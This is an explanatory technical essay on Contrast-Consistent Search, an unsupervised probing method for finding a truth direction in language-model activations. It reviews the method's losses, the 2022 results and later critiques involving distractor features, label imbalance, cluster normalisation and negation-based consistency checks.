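A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and we know this without knowing which of the two is true. Burns and colleagues argue that few other features of a text behave this way. For example, "Does the Danube flow through Vienna? Yes" and "Does the Danube flow through Vienna? No" have the same language, topic and tone, so the parts of the activations that represent those features should barely change, but one text is true and the other is false. A feature that takes opposite values in every such pair is therefore a candidate for truth, and it can be found without labelling which answers are right.

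The argument requires the model's activations to contain a feature that tracks whether the text is true. Burns and colleagues think training can produce such a feature, because truth is useful for many tasks, but they say it is unclear when a model evaluates the truth of what it reads. They also assume that the feature is a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, so that a simple probe can read it. The claim that few other features flip under negation is an unproven intuition, and later researchers have found exceptions.

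### Selecting a feature instead of grading answers

A benchmark takes the probabilities of a statement and its negation from the model's answers, and counts it against the model if they don't sum to one. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and instead trains a probe until the probabilities it outputs sum to nearly one. A sum close to one after training is therefore no evidence that the model is consistent, and the model might still answer yes to both a statement and its negation when a user asks.

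CCS also assumes that a feature that passes its consistency test probably represents truth, which is reasonable only if most other features would fail. Passing any consistency test is weaker evidence than failing it.

### Contrast pairs

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and completes each one with "Yes" and again with "No" to form a contrast pair. The two texts differ only in the answer, so the contrast doesn't depend on a "not" whose scope or tone could cause confusion. For reviews, Burns and colleagues used the answers "Positive" and "Negative". These are ordinarily only contraries, because a review can be neutral, but every item in their datasets had exactly one correct answer out of two.

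CCS runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token of each. This gives two long lists of numbers, φ⁺ for the text that ends in "Yes" and φ⁻ for the one that ends in "No".

The activations for the two texts in a pair differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Since the last word also changes in every pair, a probe that detected it instead of truth would give complementary and confident probabilities, but it would classify "Yes" as the correct answer to every question.

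Fortunately, the last word always flips in the same direction, while the direction in which truth flips depends on the question. CCS can therefore remove the effect of the last word by averaging the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracting this average from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that, along some direction, ending in "Yes" adds 3 and ending in "No" subtracts 3, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. If half the questions have the answer yes, the averages are 3 and −3, and subtracting them gives:

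| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Yes", true | 4 | 1 |
| Ends in "Yes", false | 2 | −1 |
| Ends in "No", true | −2 | 1 |
| Ends in "No", false | −4 | −1 |

Subtracting the averages makes the sign depend only on whether the text is true, instead of only on how it ends. The set needs to contain some questions whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no. If every answer were yes, the averages would also include the effect of truth, and subtracting them would leave nothing. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in each dataset.

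### The two losses

The probe turns each list of activations φ into a probability:

p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. θ is the direction that CCS is looking for. Write p⁺ for the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the one it gives to the "No" text. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

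[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is the square of the signed deviation. The second, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller probability. The table shows both for several pairs of probabilities.

| p⁺, p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
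| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained with only the consistency loss could get a perfect score by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and one trained with only the confidence loss could do so by giving every text a probability of 0. The sum of the two losses is zero only when the probe gives a probability of 1 to either the statement or its negation and 0 to the other.

The total loss also excludes features such as topic, which don't change between the two texts. A probe that relies only on such a feature gives both texts the same probability p, so its loss is (2p − 1)² + p². The minimum is 0.2, at p = 0.4, so the loss can't get near zero.

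Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as a form of the law of excluded middle. It seems closer to the law of non-contradiction, because it is zero whenever the probe fully rejects one or both of the texts. The consistency loss rules out rejecting both.

CCS gives the same loss to a probe that assigns a statement 0 and its negation 1 as to one that assigns them 1 and 0, so it can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects falsehood. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and kept the more accurate one.

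### How much does each loss contribute?

The confidence loss does more than rule out answers of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one or both losses, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Their version of the confidence loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Each range in the table spans the average accuracies on the five datasets.

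| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both losses | 87–100% |
| Confidence loss only | 81–100% |
| Consistency loss only | 60–70% |

They also tried the consistency loss with other safeguards against a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, such as fixing the length of θ. Accuracy was still only 58% to 77%.

The consistency loss alone can favour a direction that barely separates the two texts in a pair. Suppose the texts score 0.02 and 0.01 along one direction, and 3 and −2.5 along another. The sigmoid turns the first two scores into probabilities of about 0.505 and 0.502, and the other two into about 0.95 and 0.08. The consistency loss is about 0.00006 for the first direction and 0.0008 for the second, so it favours the first, even though that direction puts both texts on the same side of 0.5. The first direction's probabilities sum to nearly one only because the activations hardly vary along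 it. The confidence loss strongly favours the second direction.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that a search of this kind should measure the deviation relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their results also suggest that the consistency loss contributes less to CCS than the method's name implies. The confidence loss favours directions with a lot of variation, and the way CCS builds contrast pairs often makes truth one of the largest remaining sources of variation. The idea that negation flips truth still matters, but much of its effect comes through the choice of training texts.

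### From the probe to an answer

Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ should be the probability that the answer is yes. Training doesn't make them exactly equal, so CCS takes their average,

½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)],

and answers yes if it is above 0.5. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that this rule can be simplified. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when

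θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0.

The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two lists of activations. A probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.8 to the "No" text rates both as probably true, but CCS still answers yes. So CCS can answer questions correctly even if the probe's probabilities are inconsistent.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. They applied CCS to the BoolQ questions using UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The probe gave much more confident probabilities with encoder activations than with decoder activations, but its accuracy was 52.3% with the encoder and 97.8% with the decoder.

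### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering reviews, news topics, entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The table shows average accuracy for five of the models. Burns and colleagues excluded the sixth, T0, from their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The models' own answers are "calibrated", which here means that they shifted the threshold so that each model gave both possible answers equally often.

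| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

It was not obvious beforehand that a probe trained without labels could match the models' own answers. The advantage of four percentage points is less impressive, because it would be about two points without T5. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between the models' answers and the probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the five models with the same basic design as most of today's chatbots, CCS reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

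CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

Some of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs rather than the search for a direction. In a separate comparison on five datasets, Fry and colleagues found that random directions averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels. Keeping the better of a random direction's two readings should raise its accuracy only slightly above 50%, so 64% suggests that truth already accounts for much of the difference between the texts in a pair.

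Two other experiments suggest that CCS finds something more general than a quirk of one dataset or a copy of the model's output. Burns and colleagues trained a probe only on Amazon reviews, and it averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, about the same as probes trained on those datasets. They also ran CCS on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. When no word is missing, this model's output mostly repeats the input, so it gives little information about the right answer. CCS still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's output.

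### When the prompt misleads the model

In the experiment closest to the original motivation, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models give false answers. They began each prompt with a series of absurd questions and answers, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped a model would imitate the false answers while its activations still contained the right ones.

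UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the activations contained information that the model's answers did not reflect.

It is less clear that the model was imitating falsehoods. Burns and colleagues report that correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar text may have confused the model whether or not it was true. On film reviews, the absurd prefix made UnifiedQA less likely to output words such as "positive" and "negative" and more likely to output irrelevant ones, including numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence of imitation, but it shows the model copying the form of the prefix's answers more than their falsehood.

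The effect also appeared only in UnifiedQA, and only in its encoder. The prefix changed the average accuracy of the other models' answers by at most about three points, and raised it for RoBERTa and GPT-J. The 83.8% for UnifiedQA came from the encoder's activations. With activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues did not test a deliberately lying model, because they knew of no suitable test.

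### Results since 2022

CCS has been much more accurate on simple facts in later experiments, but it remains unreliable on some other tasks. In 2025, Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama 2 7B, using activations from the answer token. Its accuracy averaged at least 99% on statements comparing numbers, translating Spanish words and locating cities, but only 54% on the entailment task RTE and 59% on COPA, which asks about causes and effects. On SNLI it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

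*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes 100 runs of CCS on Gemma 3. In 70 of them, the resulting probe correctly classified at least 90% of a separate set of factual questions.

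## Does the negation constraint single out truth?

CCS often separates true from false very well on simple facts. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that few features other than truth satisfy its constraint. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this can't be the whole explanation, because any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the constraint perfectly.

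### Any property of the question will do

Pick a property that each question either has or lacks, such as mentioning the Danube. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives p⁺ = h to the text ending in "Yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h to the text ending in "No". Its two losses are

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = (h − h)² = 0 and

min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and here that average is h. So the probe answers yes to every question that mentions the Danube and no to every other question.

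| Question | p⁺, p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Danube flow through Vienna? | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Does the Danube flow through Madrid? | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is a whale a fish? | 0, 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Is a whale a mammal? | 0, 1 | 0 | no | yes |

This probe is right half the time and has the same loss as one that is always right. A set of 20 questions has 2²⁰ possible patterns of answers, more than a million, and for each pattern there is a probe with zero loss. Like a model's outputs, a probe's answers can be perfectly consistent at any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

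Real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect ones. They start with any probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, they replace both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum goes from 0.1 above one to 0.1 below it, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in their corrected version of CCS.

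Both proofs show only that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training might never find them and that a linear probe might be unable to represent them. The second limit matters less when there are fewer training texts than activations per text, which Schouten and Bloem note is common. A linear probe can then usually fit almost any pattern of answers to the training questions, although it may fail on new ones.

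### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS on film reviews using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They made two texts from each review, one ending with a statement that the review was positive and the other with a statement that it was negative. They then appended "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the other half.

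CCS usually identified the sentiment of the reviews when they didn't contain the extra word. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still identified sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

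At first sight this result is puzzling. The word "Banana" is in both texts of a pair, and a feature that doesn't change within a pair can't get a low CCS loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A model may represent combinations of features, so that ending in "positive" has a different effect on the activations when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" does. When CCS subtracts the average for each ending, it removes the typical effect of the ending but leaves the difference between the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews. Suppose that, along some direction, the effects are as follows:

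| Text | Before | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | 3 | 1 |
| "positive", Shed | 1 | −1 |
| "negative", Banana | −3 | −1 |
| "negative", Shed | −1 | 1 |

The averages are 2 and −2. After CCS subtracts them, the two texts in every pair have opposite values, and the random word determines which is positive. The Danube probe needed this pattern, and a linear probe can detect it.

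The next experiment replaced the random fruit with a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, gave similar results. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

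Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may simply detect whether Alice's word matches the final answer that follows it in the text, rather than the model's representation of what Alice believes. If the two words match in one text of a pair, they always differ in the other, so this feature also satisfies the constraint.

In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. With Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while doing well on other topics. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to showing a probe that tracks a character's beliefs, but its result is the least robust. With the instruction-trained T5, accuracy stayed high on both kinds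 of text, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried.

### Truth or falsehood?

A probe for falsehood has the same loss as a probe for truth, so even a search that finds the right direction can't tell which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide, which isn't possible when nobody has them.

Burns and colleagues also propose a way to tell, without labels, which of a probe's two groups is the true one. Suppose the probe puts "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "A whale is a fish" in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth and falsehood, exactly one of the sentences is true, so "The Danube flows through Vienna and a whale is a fish" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts this combined sentence in is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this as possible in principle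 and report no test of it. The method requires the model to compute whether the combined sentence is true and represent the result along the same direction.

A simpler solution is to use a few labels. If a probe is right 70% of the time under the correct reading, then choosing the reading that gets most of 15 questions with known answers right will pick the correct one about 95% of the time.

The "and" and "or" sentences are more useful as an additional constraint. When one of the two original sentences is true and the other is false, the "or" sentence is true and the "and" sentence is false. But both combined sentences mention the Danube, so the Danube probe puts them in the same group. A search that also required probes to classify combined sentences correctly would therefore reject the Danube probe, and probably the banana probe too.

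Farquhar and colleagues expect constraints of this kind to remove the most trivial distractors but leave a harder problem. Models can simulate people, and a reasonable person's beliefs also obey the rules for "not", "and" and "or". If Alice believes that the Danube flows through Madrid, she will reject the statement that it doesn't, and she will accept most sentences that follow from her belief. Logical consistency therefore can't distinguish a coherent set of false beliefs from a coherent set of true ones.

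### Is it the constraint or the contrast pairs?

Burns and colleagues tested how much the constraint contributes by dropping it in their original paper. They subtracted the activations of one text in each pair from those of the other and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. They then classified each pair by which side of zero it fell on along that direction. PCA uses neither probabilities nor a negation constraint, but it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

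Later comparisons also found no advantage for the CCS loss. On five datasets and four sets of activations, Fry and colleagues got 73% accuracy with PCA and 71% with CCS. They got 76% with a loss that favours directions along which the two texts in a pair are far apart and their midpoint is close to zero, although they used labels to choose how to weight these two criteria. They conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs and that the exact loss matters little. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

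This makes sense if truth causes most of the remaining difference between the two texts in a pair, because almost any method that looks for a large difference will then find truth.

However, something like the constraint seems to matter a great deal in one setting. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with relative consistency, which measures the deviation relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their search has an exact solution, which doesn't depend on random starting weights. The table shows accuracy on Llama 2 7B with activations from the full stop after the answer. The last column gives the range for two versions of their method.

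| Dataset | CCS (median) | PCA on differences | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 92% | 56% | 93–94% |
| Locating cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 87% | 88–89% |

On three of the five datasets, PCA did little better than guessing, while the methods that use consistency were right more than 90% of the time. The largest difference between the two texts in those datasets evidently wasn't truth. When the activations came from the answer itself, all the methods were within about a point of each other. So it is too strong to say that the constraint adds nothing, though it added little in the settings that Burns and colleagues and their first critics examined, where either truth or a distractor already dominated the differences.

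### What decides which feature the search finds

Defenders of CCS can accept the proofs and argue that what matters is which solution a simple probe finds in a real model's activations. A probe trained on labels faces a similar problem, because infinitely many rules agree on the labelled examples and disagree elsewhere, yet such probes are still useful. Most of the million patterns of answers to 20 questions don't correspond to anything the model represents. The constraint also rules out features such as topic, unless the model combines them with the answer. That leaves far fewer candidates, including truth if the model represents it.

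In a separate essay, Burns argued that the list of features that behave like truth would be short enough to go through by hand. After finding them all, one could work out which represents the model's own knowledge. In principle this needs very few labels, since seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 128 candidates.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. The more serious difficulty, as in the diamond example, is that "what is true" and "what a well-informed person would say" agree wherever people have labels, so no set of labelled questions can separate them.

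Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, is more hopeful. He suggests that methods without labels might be less likely than others to recover merely "what a human would say". That is plausible, because training on human-written labels directly rewards a probe for predicting what people would say. But the CCS loss itself does not favor truth over what a human would say. Roger also built several different probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy, so meeting both criteria does not determine a unique probe.

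That leaves salience, or how much a feature makes the activations vary, to determine which feature a method finds. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the methods didn't always find the random words. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the correct answer was more salient in Chinchilla's activations than the random word. PCA then found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found one and sometimes the other. With T5-11B on the same task, no method without labels did better than chance, although a probe trained with labels could solve it. The information was therefore in the activations, but not salient enough for the methods without labels to find.

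Even the proportion of questions whose answer is yes affects salience. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that CCS can fail when the training questions aren't balanced between the two answers. The reason is that subtracting the averages also removes part of the effect of truth. If a share s of the answers is yes, the variance due to truth that remains is

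4s(1 − s)

times what it would be in a balanced set. At 50% nothing is lost. At 90% only 36% of the variance remains, and a weaker distractor can win. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets using the correct answers, so their results depended on labels in a way that is easy to overlook.

The exact method that Schouten and Bloem propose scores every direction by its relative consistency, so a user could at least see when several features compete. They found that the datasets on which CCS is unreliable are those where no single feature stands out. This check is useful, but it wouldn't detect a dataset where the only feature that stands out is the wrong one.

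### Removing distractors before the search

If distractors win because they are salient, one can try to remove them first. Laurito and colleagues do this with a method they call cluster normalisation:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Whatever flips within a pair, including truth, cancels out, and whatever the two texts share remains.
2. Group the pairs by these averages with a standard clustering program. If half the reviews end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", the program should find two groups without anyone telling it about the words.
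3. Within each group, subtract the average of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text, and do the same for the "negative" texts. Then rescale both.
4. Train CCS or any similar probe on the result.

In the example with bananas and sheds, the four values were 3, 1, −3 and −1. Each is now the average of its own group, so subtracting that average makes all four zero, and the random word no longer separates the pairs. The effect of truth remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

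The table shows average accuracy on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The last three rows use a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions. The "literal" prompt tells the model to take each question literally and avoid myths, and the "professor" prompt attributes the answers to a careful Professor Smith.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
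|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Misconceptions, "literal" prompt | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Misconceptions, "professor" prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the accuracy lost to the random words. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but not PCA. Even before normalisation, Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than in the earlier experiments. On Mistral-7B, the accuracy of most CCS probes on sentiment fell to chance, but only a few predicted her opinion.

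The method did not change accuracy on the misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues had already found that accuracy on such questions can depend on instructions that shouldn't affect what a model knows. Laurito and colleagues conclude that there was no distractor to remove, and that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge the model represents. But a probe trained with labels was right 81% of the time with every prompt (last column), so the activations seem to have contained the answers whichever prompt was used. The prompt may instead have changed how prominent those answers were.

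The method groups pairs only by what their two texts have in common. Truth flips within a pair, so it cancels out in the average and survives the normalisation. But "this is what Alice would say" also flips within a pair, so it survives too. Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from the knowledge of someone it is simulating.

### Testing a probe on explicit negations

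Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't guarantee that it finds a truth direction either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained this way failed to generalise to negated statements. A probe that accepts both "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Danube does not flow through Vienna" has learned something other than truth, even if it does well on sentences without "not". Singh and colleagues' probe on RoBERTa had the same fault, classifying only 26% of negated sentences correctly.

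Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS. According to Farquhar and colleagues, they found that it sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and they argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Together, their two results suggest using negation to filter out bad probes, whether or not those probes were trained with labels.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply such a filter to CCS. They pair each statement with an opposite one, follow each with "Yes" and "No", and check whether the four probabilities are consistent. Each pair contains one "safe" and one "harmful" claim about a social group. In one dataset, the two claims differ only by a "not". Another also includes looser opposites, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional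 to lead".

Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's probabilities for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Polar Consistency measures how far they are apart:

½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻).

The two signs, each +1 or −1, make the score negative if the probe prefers one statement when the answer is "Yes" and the other when it is "No". The Contradiction Index is

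s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻,

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows of the table are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues. The fourth completes another of their examples, and the last is a probe that has learned nothing.

| Probe | s⁺, s⁻ | h⁺, h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe statement | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
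| Accepts only the harmful statement | 0.14, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both, and its preference reverses | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.84, 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Accepts both, and its preference is stable | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The best Polar Consistency score is zero, although the name suggests that higher is better. Sadiekh and colleagues describe negative values as the mark of a probe that accepts or rejects both statements, but the fourth row is such a case and scores +0.53. If the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" sum to one for each statement, the score reduces to (s⁺ + h⁺ − 1)², the square of the signed deviation for the two statements, and can't be negative. A negative score therefore also requires that "Yes" and "No" don't sum to one for at least one statement. An average over many pairs can also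 hide contradictions, because positive and negative scores cancel.

The Contradiction Index is easier to interpret. If "Yes" and "No" sum to one, it is the probability that two independent verdicts would be the same, so 1 minus the index is the quantity inside Calanzone and colleagues' logical loss. Both measures have the drawback of counting uncertainty as contradiction. A probe that gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation is perfectly consistent but scores 0.48 on the index.

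Sadiekh and colleagues computed both scores for every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions had lower Contradiction Indexes and higher accuracy. But the median index in the larger models' accurate layers was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of a probe that has learned nothing. Most of these probes classified most statements correctly but did not separate them sharply.

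A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this shifted Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average, while the two kinds of safe and harmful pairs differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures. The probes were therefore responding to "not" itself and not just to an extra word. They also could not have succeeded by treating "not" as a sign of harm, since it appeared in about half the harmful statements and half the safe ones.

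Still, a probe could pass all these checks by tracking which statements are socially acceptable. Negating an offensive claim usually makes it acceptable, just as negating a false claim makes it true, and in this dataset the two changes nearly always happen together. Distinguishing truth from acceptability would require pairs in which the unpleasant statement is true and the pleasant one is false, such as "Smoking causes cancer" and "Smoking does not cause cancer".
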